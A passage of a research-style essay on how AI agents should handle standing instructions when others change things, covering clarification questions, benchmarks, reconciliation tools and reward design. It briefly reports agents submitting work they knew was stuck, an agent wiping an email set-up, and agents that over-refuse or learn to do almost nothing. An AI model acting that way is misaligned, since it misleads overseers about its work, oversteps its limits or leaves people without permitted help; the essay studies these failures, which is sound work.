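An agent told to "Lock the front door at 11 every night" locks it at 11. A housemate comes home at 11:20 and forgets to lock the door, and at 11:30 the agent finds it unlocked. The agent didn't unlock the door, so under the rule it should leave the door alone, possibly until morning. Most people in the house would be unhappy with that.

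Here, unlike in shared code, leaving the other person's change in place could do more harm than reversing it. Leaving the door unlocked all night could do serious harm, while anyone indoors can undo an unwanted locking in a few seconds. The main danger of locking it is that the housemate has taken out the rubbish without a key. If the agent puts the chance of this at 20%, the formula favours locking the door unless locking someone out is more than four times as bad as leaving the house unlocked overnight. The agent can also wait ten minutes, by which time most people have come back from the bins.

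Steinberger's exception for explicit requests might fix the rule, depending on how the agent reads the instruction. "Keep the front door locked overnight" is plainly a request to lock the door again if someone unlocks it. "Lock the front door at 11" may not be, so the agent still has to choose between the readings.

An agent can't always safely revert its own changes either. Suppose it ordered two extra litres of milk on Friday, and a housemate has since planned to bake with them. Cancelling the order would undo only the agent's work but still spoil the housemate's plan. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting side effects, raises a similar concern about the never-acted baseline, which gives an agent a reason to reverse its past actions even when doing so causes harm. An agent also needs a reliable record of which changes were its own.

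*Cassette-Editor* (2026), a video editor that people share with an AI agent, takes the opposite approach and lets the agent undo whole steps, whoever made them. Keeping every accepted edit in one shared history reduces the danger, because people can revise the result afterwards. The editor also blocks manual edits while the agent is working. That may be tolerable in a video project, but few people would accept it for a light switch.

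For homes and offices, Steinberger's rule works better as a default. The agent should leave other people's changes alone unless the instruction was clearly meant to prevent them, or a change looks accidental and leaving it would probably do more harm than reversing it. With this default, the agent would shut the stair gate and lock the forgotten door, but leave the porch light on for the housemate who turned it back on at 11:10.

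## When should the agent ask?

An agent that can't tell whether to order the milk can ask someone a clarification question, meaning one whose answer settles what the instruction requires. Asking takes that person's time, and the answer may come late or not at all, so the agent needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### What an answer is worth

An answer helps only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would skip the milk order whatever the instruction-giver replied, it shouldn't ask.

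Let p(i) be the probability that the instruction-giver meant reading i, and let L(a, i) be the loss from taking action a when reading i is right. Without asking, the best the agent can do is choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

loss without asking = the minimum, over all actions a, of Σ p(i) × L(a, i)

The agent should ask when:

cost of the question + expected loss after the answer < loss without asking

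The downsides of asking include the attention the question takes and any harm from the delay. Some loss can remain after the answer, for instance because the agent misunderstood it. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) proves a version of this rule for a robot that can ask one question before it acts.

Suppose it is Friday and the agent sees the two litres that the housemate bought. From the instruction and past events, it has put the probability of "keep two litres in stock" at 0.7 and of "order regardless" at 0.3. A needless order costs 2 and a missed one costs 4. (These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.)

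- Order: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4
- Skip: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

The agent should skip the order if it can't ask. A perfect answer would reduce its expected loss by 1.2, but asking would add a loss of 1.5, so the agent shouldn't ask. With these losses, greater uncertainty wouldn't justify the question either. The answer is most valuable when the first reading has a probability of two thirds, and even then both actions have an expected loss of about 1.33, which is less than the loss from asking.

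### One answer can serve many runs

The result is different if the housemate is likely to buy milk again, because the agent can store the answer and use it on later runs. The table compares the total expected losses.

| What the agent does | Situation arises once | Situation arises five times |
|---|---|---|
| Orders every time | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Skips every time | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Asks the first time and follows the answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

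Asking is already the best choice if the situation will arise twice, because skipping both times has an expected loss of 2.4. An agent with a standing instruction should therefore be more willing to ask than one with a single task, even when each mistake is small.

But the expected loss is 6.0 only if the agent learns nothing from its mistakes. Suppose it skips the order, and an instruction-giver who wanted the milk would always complain. The agent would then make the mistake at most once, with an expected loss of 1.2, so skipping the order and waiting for a complaint would be better than asking. If people complain about only half of the missed orders, the expected loss over five occasions rises to about 2.3, and asking is better again. People often don't notice that an agent has wrongly stood down, so the agent shouldn't rely on complaints to correct it.

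The wording of the question also matters. The answer to "Is the milk in the fridge for everyone?" helps only this week, while the answer to "If someone else has bought milk for everyone, should I still order?" could settle every similar week. The instruction-giver can also answer the second question without knowing what is in the fridge.

The agent could even ask the question on the day it receives the instruction. The person is already thinking about milk then, so the burden of answering might be only 0.5, compared with 1.5 later. Asking early is less of a burden on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the agent will ever need the answer. The agent should wait to ask about rarer situations, because otherwise the person would have to answer too many questions just to set up a milk order.

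### Robots that act, ask or refuse

An earlier robot system, KnowNo (2023), asked for help whenever more than one action remained plausible. CATWAY, published in November 2026, also considers how bad each mistake would be. It sorts instructions into four kinds and assigns a loss to each response:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
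| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, the robot carries it out when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6. If the instruction could only be clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19. Someone who dislikes being asked questions can raise the numbers in the "ask" row without retraining anything. Doubling them lowers the first threshold from 5/6 to 5/7.

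This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things given a probability of 80% are true about 80% of the time. Derner had a language model classify each instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it was. A statistical model fitted on 432 labelled household instructions turned these answers into probabilities.

Derner tested CATWAY with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 other household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a prompt that told the model to choose between acting, asking and refusing, and 0.57 for a prompt that also included the table of losses. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but it needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

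Outside the household tests, CATWAY was significantly better than a prompt that states the losses for only two of the six model set-ups in each of the two comparisons. Stating the losses in the prompt may therefore be good enough for many household agents, especially when the stakes are low.

The ten classifications were a poor guide to confidence. They were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the set-up, but the agent may only have been repeating one guess. For two set-ups, a version that relied on these votes alone never carried out a clear instruction. In the new robot settings, one of these models unanimously and correctly classified 42 instructions as clear, but this version would have asked about all of them.

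CATWAY's losses don't quite fit the milk order. They assign no penalty to a question about an ambiguous instruction, but even a necessary question burdens the household. They also cover a single decision, so they leave out the benefit of reusing an answer. In the tests, the replies were scripted and the robots didn't carry out their plans.

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that receives a new instruction while still working on another. The robot can combine the two jobs, do the new one later, interrupt its work or ask. If the action or the place is unclear, it always asks and offers a short list of possible meanings. It also checks whether its plan already contains the same step, to avoid doing it twice, but this check wouldn't reveal that a housemate had done it.

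The researchers wrote 120 test episodes, of which 21 called for a question. Many came in pairs with similar wording but a different place or stage of the robot's work, so a robot that ignored what it was doing would get one of each pair wrong. CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 59.2% for a language model asked directly for the decision and 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the whole plan. With a larger model, CIRRA scored 91.6% and asking the model directly scored 87.5%, so much of this advantage may disappear as models improve.

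CIRRA doesn't account for the burden of answering a question, and some of the questions it counts as correct would annoy people. The benchmark requires a room as the destination, so "The garage recycling goes out to the curb too" counts as unclear. A robot that has to ask about this should ask once and remember the answer, since the recycling will go out again. The team also tested CIRRA on a real humanoid robot in 125 trials, but these didn't cover clarification questions.

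### Do software agents ask when they should?

Most of the evidence on whether agents ask at the right time comes from tests on one-off software jobs with missing information, where a simulated person usually knows the answer. These tests show little about what agents do when a housemate has acted, but they measure whether agents recognise what they don't know.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much asking can help. It used 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client for as long as they liked, and then had to build the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Among the nine models that could ask, GPT-6 Astra completed the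 most tasks, at 67%.

Those agents had instructions to clarify the important details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and put several gaps in each, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory requirements. An agent had a tool for asking a person, and it could succeed only by resolving every gap. The table shows how often models succeeded at least once in three attempts and what share of the gaps they asked about.

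| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it could ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more sensibly. In 45% of the failed attempts that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty wouldn't be enough to fix that.

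The agents also needed to investigate before they knew what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A milk agent should likewise check the order history before asking. It may find the answer there, or a problem it wouldn't have thought to ask about.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly an answer loses value as an agent works. The researchers removed information from tasks and supplied it after the agent had done between 10% and 90% of the expected work. In one set of short tasks, agents that had the full goal from the start succeeded at least once in three attempts 80% of the time. This fell to 78% when the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths, which was about the same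 as never receiving it. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer.

The result for goals came from only 18 pairings of a task and a model. In a set of software repairs, even a very late answer about the goal helped, while in a set of office tasks the timing of the answer made no reliable difference. Still, an agent should normally ask "Which reading did you mean?" before starting the run, because it is a question about the goal.

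When left to decide for themselves, the models didn't ask that early. Over 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a standing instruction, an answer that arrives too late for this Friday can still help next Friday, but tests on one-off tasks can't measure that benefit.

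### When people tire of questions

Some benchmarks mark agents down for needless questions. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents, does this for redundant ones. Trinh and colleagues combine precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about):

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The tested models' precision ranged from 26% to 57%. In a home, people would soon learn to ignore an agent whose questions missed the point this often.

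CATWAY had low losses, but it also asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for the simple prompt, and carried out only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%.

Fatigue makes the next question more of a burden and careless answers more likely. If one in ten answers about the milk is wrong, asking once and following the answer over five occasions has an expected loss of 2.8, including the burden of the question. If one in three is wrong, the expected loss is 5.8, only slightly below the 6.0 for skipping without asking.

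The agent can reduce the burden by grouping questions that aren't urgent and making them quick to answer. OpenClaw's *Ask user* tells agents to offer two to four options, with the recommended one first. It also tells them not to use the tool to ask whether they may proceed or to have their own plans confirmed. These rules are sensible, but the document gives no evidence of how well agents follow them.

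If a housemate turned the porch light back on at 11:10, even a good question sent to the instruction-giver's phone at 11:15 could easily be more annoying than leaving the light on. The agent can leave it on that night and, if this keeps happening, ask about the general rule the next day.

### Acting without waiting for an answer

The agent can often take a reversible step without asking, and report it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends a prompt that tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Another prompt tells the model to stop for clarification only if the task has changed significantly, the model can't proceed, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive.

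Suppose the grocer accepts cancellations until midnight but won't take late orders. The agent orders the milk and sends a message explaining why it was unsure. Let reading the message cost 0.3, and let there be an 80% chance that the instruction-giver cancels an unwanted order in time. Ignoring the small effort of cancelling, the expected loss is:

0.3 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.58

Placing the order and sending a message so that someone can cancel it is better than silently skipping the order (1.2) or stopping to ask (1.5). Ordering was the worse guess when nobody could correct it, but here it is the choice people can undo. The advantage depends on someone reading the message. If the chance of a timely cancellation is below about 36%, the agent should skip the order instead.

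An agent can hold an invoice reminder until the afternoon with little harm, but nobody can take back a payment demand once the client has read it. If the agent holds a reminder, it should say so, or the debt may go uncollected.

After asking a question, an agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a way for a model to do this and wait only when it reaches a step that needs the answer. If the agent is unsure about one client, it can ask and send the other reminders while it waits. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, lets an agent look up past records while a confirmation request is pending.

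### When nobody replies

Many runs happen while the instruction-giver is asleep or at work. OpenClaw waits 15 minutes for an answer by default and an hour at most. If nobody answers an ordinary question, the agent continues using its best judgment. If the question concerned something only a person can do, such as signing in to a website, work that depends on it stays blocked. Nexus doesn't treat an expired question or an unavailable channel as approval.

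These rules fit together if the agent distinguishes preferences from permission. The instruction-giver has already authorised a milk order every Friday, so if they don't reply, the agent can act on its best guess about whether they want this week's order. Without a reply, it still lacks permission to do something new, such as cancelling the arrangement or buying yoghurt. The agent can state its default in the question: "I'll skip this week's milk unless you tell me otherwise by six."

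An hour is still too short a wait for someone who checks messages after work. Anthropic describes how a program can save the agent's session, shut down and resume when the person responds. The agent should then check the fridge or the invoice again in case something has changed.

A known schedule also lets the agent ask early. If it can see on Thursday evening that a housemate has bought milk, it can ask then and have the answer before Friday's run. Some agents can't ask, since OpenClaw doesn't give its question tool to hidden helper agents or other secondary runs. These agents could leave the question in their reports for the instruction-giver to find later.

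A late reply is still useful. If the agent skips this Friday's order and the answer arrives on Saturday, the expected loss over five occasions is 2.7 (1.5 from asking and 1.2 from the first week), which is less than half the loss from never asking.

### Whom to ask

The person who gave the instruction may not know what a housemate has done. Software benchmarks tend to obscure this problem. In SWE-Clar, for example, the simulated client had the complete requirements, and a second AI system checked each reply before the agent saw it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete software requests, distinguishes whether a user can answer a question from whether the answer would help.

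If there is only a 40% chance that the instruction-giver knows who the milk is for, asking them is worth about 0.48, compared with 1.2 if they were certain to know. The housemate who bought the milk almost certainly knows. The agent should generally ask the person who acted about facts, and the instruction-giver about what the instruction requires.

In the invoice case, that means asking the colleague whether they agreed to an extension, and asking the instruction-giver what to send to clients who have one. The client also knows about the phone call, but has a reason to remember a generous deadline. Asking the client could also embarrass the firm by revealing that colleagues hadn't spoken to each other.

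The person who knows the facts may not have the authority to decide. Ash, the agent that wiped its email set-up, had asked the wrong person. OpenClaw restricts who can answer some questions and states that an answer doesn't give the agent more permissions. Similarly, a housemate can tell the agent that this week's milk is for everyone without gaining the power to cancel all future orders.

Sometimes the best person to ask is someone who didn't set up the agent. Suppose the pill dispenser is about to release a tablet, but the agent has reason to think the father may already have had one. The daughter who set up the dispenser may be at work and not know whether he has, but he and her brother are in the house. A question on the dispenser's screen would reach someone who knows, while a message to the daughter's phone might only worry her. If nobody answers, the agent shouldn't guess using the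 made-up figures from the milk order example. The daughter should have agreed beforehand with a doctor or pharmacist what the agent should do when it can't tell whether her father has had his dose.

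## What should the agent check and record at each run?

An agent that asks about an extension one Monday needs to be able to find the answer the next Monday, know whether it still applies, and learn what other people have changed since. Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with programs that keep computer systems in a chosen state while other people and programs change them.

The invoice reminder shows how much their methods help. Suppose invoice 207, for £800, is due on Friday 1 May, and the agent sends the client a reminder on Monday 4 May. On Thursday 7 May, a colleague agrees by phone that the client can pay by 29 May. The agent next runs on Monday 11 May.

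### Comparing what is there with what should be there

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a group of computers. Its users declare a desired state, such as five running copies of a program. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains that programs called controllers keep comparing the current state with the desired one and make changes to bring them closer, much as a thermostat does with room temperature. If only one copy is running, a controller starts four more.

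Controllers work from the current state rather than reports of individual events, an approach Kubernetes calls "level-based". When someone deletes a copy, the request that triggers the controller doesn't mention the deletion. The controller discovers it by reading the cluster's state, so a lost message does little harm. An invoice agent that relied on payment notifications would chase a client who had already paid if the notification was lost. An agent that reads the spreadsheet every Monday would see the payment, provided someone had entered it.

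The drawback is that the controller doesn't check why a copy is missing, so it replaces even a copy that an engineer deleted on purpose. This is the upkeep reading, and it works well in a cluster because an engineer who wants fewer copies can change the declared number.

Some controllers, such as the Job controller, run a task to completion and then mark it as finished. If each Monday's reminder to a client were a job of this kind, the agent would retry until the reminder had gone out and then do nothing more about it until the next week.

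### Reporting a change before reversing it

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers and networks from a written configuration and keeps a record of what it manages. HashiCorp calls it drift when the real servers no longer match that record, often because someone changed them by hand.

HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* walks through an example in which someone replaces a server's network access rules by hand. An ordinary Terraform run would try to put the old rules back. A "refresh-only" run lists the change and, if the user approves, updates Terraform's record without touching the server. The user then decides whether to keep or reverse the change, according to HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*. HashiCorp also offers automatic periodic checks for drift.

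Updating the record isn't enough to keep the change, because the configuration still specifies the old rules and the next ordinary run would try to restore them. A standing instruction can cause the same problem. An agent may note that a client has an extension, but if it simply follows "remind each client whose invoice is unpaid" again the following Monday, it will still send the reminder. It has to store the exception where it will affect the decision to send.

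### Comparing three versions

An agent that compares the spreadsheet only with its instruction finds an unpaid invoice and sends a reminder. To see whether anyone has changed the invoice, it also needs to know what the spreadsheet looked like at its last run.

One Kubernetes command, `kubectl apply`, compares three versions: the user's configuration file, the live settings and the file as the user last applied it. In an example from Kubernetes, a file specifies which release of a program to run and a waiting time, but not the number of copies. Someone sets the number of copies to two with a separate command. The user then edits the file to choose a newer release and delete the waiting time. When the user applies the file again, the command:

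- installs the newer release
- removes the waiting time, which was in the last-applied version but is no longer in the file
- leaves the two copies alone, because the file has never mentioned them.

The last-applied version serves only to detect deletions. The file does mention the release, so the command would have overwritten any change someone else had made to the release.

An invoice agent can use the older version in other ways. The table shows what the agent could learn on 11 May from its copy of the row for invoice 207.

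| What happened after 4 May | Row on 4 May | Row on 11 May | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client paid | Unpaid, £800, due 1 May | Paid, £800, due 1 May | No reminder is necessary |
| A colleague corrected the amount | Unpaid, £800, due 1 May | Unpaid, £650, due 1 May | The old reminder gave the wrong sum |
| A colleague entered the extension | Unpaid, £800, due 1 May | Unpaid, £800, due 29 May | Someone has moved the deadline |
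| A colleague agreed the extension by phone | Unpaid, £800, due 1 May | Unpaid, £800, due 1 May | Nothing |

The older version is most useful in the third case. The invoice is still unpaid, so the instruction as worded still calls for a reminder, but the new date is a reason to check first. In the fourth case, the phone call didn't change the spreadsheet, so keeping more old copies of it wouldn't help.

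The agent also needs to know which changes are normal, such as the porch light being on again at 11 each night.

### Recording who set what

Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes a newer method that records who manages each setting. If one person or program tries to apply a different value to a setting that another manages, the system rejects the request and reports a conflict. The requester can then force the change, give up its claim to the setting, or accept the existing value and share ownership.

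Strimzi (2026) adopted this method after its software got into loops with other programs. Each time another program changed something, Strimzi's software restored its own version, which could lead the other program to make the change again. With separate ownership, each program can manage its own settings. In the office, the colleague in accounts might own the due date, and the agent might own the "last reminder" column.

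Programs can use the same ownership records in opposite ways, so the records alone don't settle whether a particular override deserves respect. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers force their own values on objects they own and manage, because they might be unable to resolve a conflict. A post from Kubernetes (2022) describes Kluctl, a deployment tool that won't overwrite a setting it no longer owns unless the user explicitly tells it to. An AI agent can read messages and ask questions, so it has less excuse than a simple controller for forcing a change.

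Ownership also matters when one party takes over a job from another. In Kubernetes' example, a user wants an automatic scaler to start choosing how many copies of a program to run. If the user deletes their own number before the scaler has claimed the setting, the system falls back to one copy. The simplest solution is to leave the number in place until the scaler takes over. Similarly, if a colleague offers to chase a client, the agent should keep contacting the client until the colleague confirms they have started, or the client may hear from nobody.

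### Changes between reading and acting

Suppose the agent reads the spreadsheet at 9:00 and sends its reminders at 9:20, but the client pays at 9:10. Many databases offer conditional writes for this kind of problem. The program reads version 41 of a record and submits a change that the database saves only if the record is still at version 41. If someone has changed the record, the database rejects the write and the program has to read the record again.

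A conditional write keeps the agent from overwriting a colleague's change to the spreadsheet, but it can't stop an unneeded reminder from reaching the client, because the email service doesn't check the spreadsheet before sending. The agent could first write "reminder going out" in the client's row, on condition that the row hasn't changed, and then send the email at once. Colleagues who see the note will also know not to send their own reminder. A payment could still arrive in the few seconds between the two steps. The note should also expire, because otherwise a crash before the email is sent could leave the client without a reminder.

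Rereading just before acting removes most of the risk. If other people change a record once a week on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change during a period t, measured in weeks, is:

1 − e^(−t)

The chance that the information is out of date is 63% for notes from last Monday and about 0.2% for a reading taken 20 minutes ago. Real changes aren't random (many clients may pay on Monday mornings, for example), but the difference would usually still be large.

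The agent should also guard against repeating its own actions by attaching an identifier to each request, such as "invoice 207, week of 11 May". A service that supports this will act only once on each identifier, so the agent must reuse the original when it retries. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restarting from a saved point may word a request slightly differently, causing the outside service to treat it as new and repeat an irreversible action. An identifier won't stop a colleague from sending a separate reminder by hand.

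### The reading that each device builds in

| Device | Reading |
|---|---|
| Control loop that runs all the time | Upkeep |
| The same comparison, made once a week | Result |
| Job that runs until it is complete | Act |
| Ordinary Terraform run | Result, each time someone runs it |
| Refresh-only Terraform run | None, because a person decides |
| Kubernetes' three-version comparison | Result, for the settings in the file |
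| Field ownership | None, but it can limit whose changes a program overwrites |
| Conditional write | None |
| Duplicate-proof request | Act, at most once per period |

So a developer who builds a household agent around a control loop has chosen the upkeep reading, perhaps without meaning to. Small design details can also change the reading. For example, if everyone in a household ordered milk through one account and the grocer accepted only one order per week under a shared identifier, that limit would enforce something close to the done-by-anyone reading.

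### What doesn't carry over to homes and offices

These devices work only if someone has declared the desired state. In Server-Side Apply, users are supposed to submit every setting they have an opinion about, but a person giving an agent a standing instruction usually says one sentence. The agent has to infer the rest, and if it infers the wrong state, even a precise comparison will consistently lead to the wrong action.

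Much of what matters is also hidden from the agent. People and programs change a Kubernetes cluster through a central server that holds the cluster's current state, but no such server records phone calls, cash purchases or a housemate's plans for the evening.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. Kubernetes' designers accept that a cluster may never become stable, because its controllers can keep correcting it. But repeated corrections won't satisfy a client who receives a payment demand by mistake.

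Finally, a household agent should decide what needs doing from the current state, but it shouldn't ignore events as completely as a controller does. It also needs to know when things changed, which the current state doesn't show.

### A proposed record

The proposed record below combines these devices with the earlier discussion of purpose, authority and questions. No study has tested it as a whole. The agent would keep one record for each standing instruction, along with the instruction's exact words.

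| Entry | Invoice example on the morning of 11 May |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Collect overdue payments without pressing clients who have an agreement. The instruction-giver confirmed this on 4 May. |
| Expected state | A few invoices are usually unpaid on Monday. After the run, each client who owes an overdue payment has had one reminder this week. |
| Last state seen | 4 May, 9:00: invoice 207 unpaid, £800, due 1 May. The agent sent a reminder. |
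| Who may override | The colleague in accounts can change payment terms. Clients can't. |
| Answers already given | "Don't chase anyone with an extension until the new date has passed." From the instruction-giver, 4 May. |
| Review date | 3 August |

If the agent has only guessed the purpose of an instruction, it should record that purpose as a guess. Otherwise, it may later treat the guess as something the person who gave the instruction said. The agent should also record a source and an end date for any exception, such as an extension for one client.

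Ding and colleagues suggest attaching similar details to each item an agent remembers, including who authorised its use, where it came from and which decisions it influenced. Recording those decisions helps the agent repair mistakes. If an email about an extension turns out to concern a different invoice, the agent can find the reminders it skipped because of that email and send them.

### A proposed order of checks

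1. Check that the instruction is still in force, that its review date hasn't passed and that the run isn't badly late.
2. Read the current state from its source without relying on notes.
3. Compare it with the last state seen and the expected state, and set aside changes that the agent made itself.
4. Look for reasons in the logs, messages and calendar that the agent has permission to read, even if the state looks normal.
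5. Decide whether to act, stand down or ask, using earlier answers that still apply.
6. Before acting, read the state again, then use a conditional write and a duplicate-proof request where possible.
7. Record what the agent found, what it did and why, including when it stood down.

The second step addresses the failures in ClawMark, where agents often missed silent changes between working days. The fourth step is included because comparing versions can't reveal a change that didn't alter the state. If the colleague mentioned the extension in an email to the office, the agent could find it during this step and hold the reminder until Monday 1 June.

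If the phone call left no record, the agent will still send the reminder on 11 May after following all seven steps. The office could prevent this more easily than the agent could, by adding an "agreed until" column to the spreadsheet and asking colleagues to fill it in after such calls.

### How much could a better record help?

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that return in successive versions. In one, the agent must always publish a web page on the same port, but later versions change how to deploy it, which path to use, who has permission and which branch of the code to work from. This resembles a standing instruction because the goal stays the same while the conditions change. But each version comes with its own instructions and nothing changes while the agent works, so these tasks give little evidence about whether agents notice unannounced changes.

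On command-line tasks like this one, eight models solved 43.6% of the versions on average, but they solved every version of a task only 21.5% of the time. An agent that handles most Monday runs correctly may still be unlikely to get through a series of changes without a mistake.

Xu and colleagues attribute some failures to memories that keep only the latest state. When a new rule overwrites an old one, the agent loses the old rule and the reason for the change, even if the old rule still applies in some cases. For each revision, their method, EvoMem, records the old entry, the new entry, the reason, the evidence and the time.

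The gains were modest. In the terminal tasks, success rose to 46.0% of versions and 27.6% of complete series. The terminal agent had no lasting memory of its own, so some of the gain may have come from having any notes at all. In a set of programming tasks, average success rose only from 27.9% to 28.3%, and two of the eight models did worse. In a third set, agents that already had a memory answered questions about users' changing preferences with 49.0% accuracy, up from 47.3%.

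Among the preference questions, accuracy rose by about five points on those about how a preference had developed over time, but fell by about one point on those about conflicting preferences. This supports keeping dates and reasons in the record. It also suggests that a fuller history won't by itself help an agent decide whose wishes should prevail.

The entry for who may override has less research behind it. Of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 72 dealt with what gives that information authority to influence an action, and 27 offered any way to roll back its effects. They call these counts estimates, but they searched specifically for work on authority and rollback, so they probably didn't miss a large literature.

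### What the record costs

A log of who turned on the porch light and when also shows when each housemate comes home. The housemates may not know about the log, and the person who set up the agent is the most likely to have access to it. The agent should therefore store only what the job requires. For most purposes, "Someone needed the light until midnight on Tuesday" is enough, and the agent can delete that within a few days. For a shared invoice, the name of the colleague who agreed to the extension is worth keeping because it shows that they had the authority to agree.

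Deleting information is hard because, as Ding and colleagues point out, agents may remove an entry from one place while summaries and other copies survive. They also note that unalterable logs help people check what an agent did but conflict with requests to delete personal information. EvoMem's history has this problem because it only adds entries. A household agent probably doesn't need a permanent history of the porch light, but a firm may have good reason to keep a permanent history of its payment demands.

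Old entries can also mislead the agent, for example after a client's extension ends or the colleague in accounts moves to a job with no say over payment terms. End dates and the review date limit this, but they don't catch gradual drift, where each step looks harmless. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that slowly turns into permission to skip purchase confirmation. Similarly, an invoice agent that has granted the same client three exceptions could start treating that client as exempt. At each review, the agent should reread the instruction's original wording and show the instruction-giver the exceptions made since.

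## Can agents be trained to read standing instructions well?

Even with a good record of events, a model whose habits suit acting alone may read that a housemate has bought milk and order more anyway. Developers have two main ways of shaping such habits. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

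### Training in a world with one actor

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, describe several common environments for AI agents, including the simulated online shop WebShop, as "single-actor". In these environments, the agent is the only one making decisions, and nothing changes until it acts. *State2State* (2026) deliberately reduces training to an agent and its environment. It picks a target from the states the agent could reach, then rewards the agent for matching it. The agent is rewarded for a result, but the training includes no one else, such as a housemate, who could bring about that result first.

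In a world like this, the act and result readings usually call for the same behaviour, so rewarding the action teaches the same habit as rewarding the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* how this can go wrong even when the scoring is correct. In one of their games, an agent gained points for apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had some practice without monsters and didn't have this problem.

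An agent trained only in homes where the fridge was empty could similarly learn to order milk every Friday, when its developers meant it to make sure there was milk. A language model may be less prone to this mistake than the agent in the game, because it has read a great deal about how households work. But the training itself would not favor either habit.

### What different rewards teach

Suppose a developer trains an agent on simulated Fridays. On some of them the fridge is empty, and on others a housemate has bought two litres for everyone and nobody wants more. The table shows the score for each choice under four possible rewards. (The numbers are invented.)

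| Reward | Empty fridge, agent orders | Empty fridge, agent stands down | Housemate's milk, agent orders | Housemate's milk, agent stands down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each order | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if there are at least two litres, minus 0.1 per order | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −2 for each unwanted order | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −2 for each unwanted order, −4 for each missed one | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

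With no housemate, only the empty-fridge columns matter, and the first two rewards train the agent to order. Once a housemate also shops, the first reward still reinforces duplicate orders, so more training would only strengthen the habit. The second reward trains the agent not to order when there is already milk. The small penalty per order is needed because without it the agent would score 1 whether or not it bought the spare milk.

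The third reward causes the opposite error. If the agent can't see into the fridge and the housemate buys milk on 30% of Fridays, ordering scores −0.6 on average and standing down scores 0. The agent therefore learns never to order, although the household needs milk on 70% of Fridays. Under the fourth reward, standing down scores −2.8 on average, so the agent learns to order.

An agent can learn to do almost nothing even when its reward counts successes as well as mistakes. In *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helps a simulated person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The two share a reward of 1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each wrong one. After training with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant built almost nothing. The researchers think this happened because most of its early guesses were wrong, so the clearest signal it received was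 that changing blocks loses points.

Their own method predicts the person's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200. The assistant also reduced the work for real players and could learn from a correction. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A household agent would need the same skill when someone turns the porch light back on, although the person correcting it may not be the one who gave the instruction.

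Rewards for a recurring task should also cover several runs. In the earlier milk example, asking a question wasn't worthwhile for a single Friday but was if the situation recurred. An agent scored on each Friday separately would learn never to ask, while one scored on several Fridays together could learn to ask and save the answer. Longer episodes would also show whether the agent resumes sending reminders after an extension ends.

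### Adding changes to existing tasks

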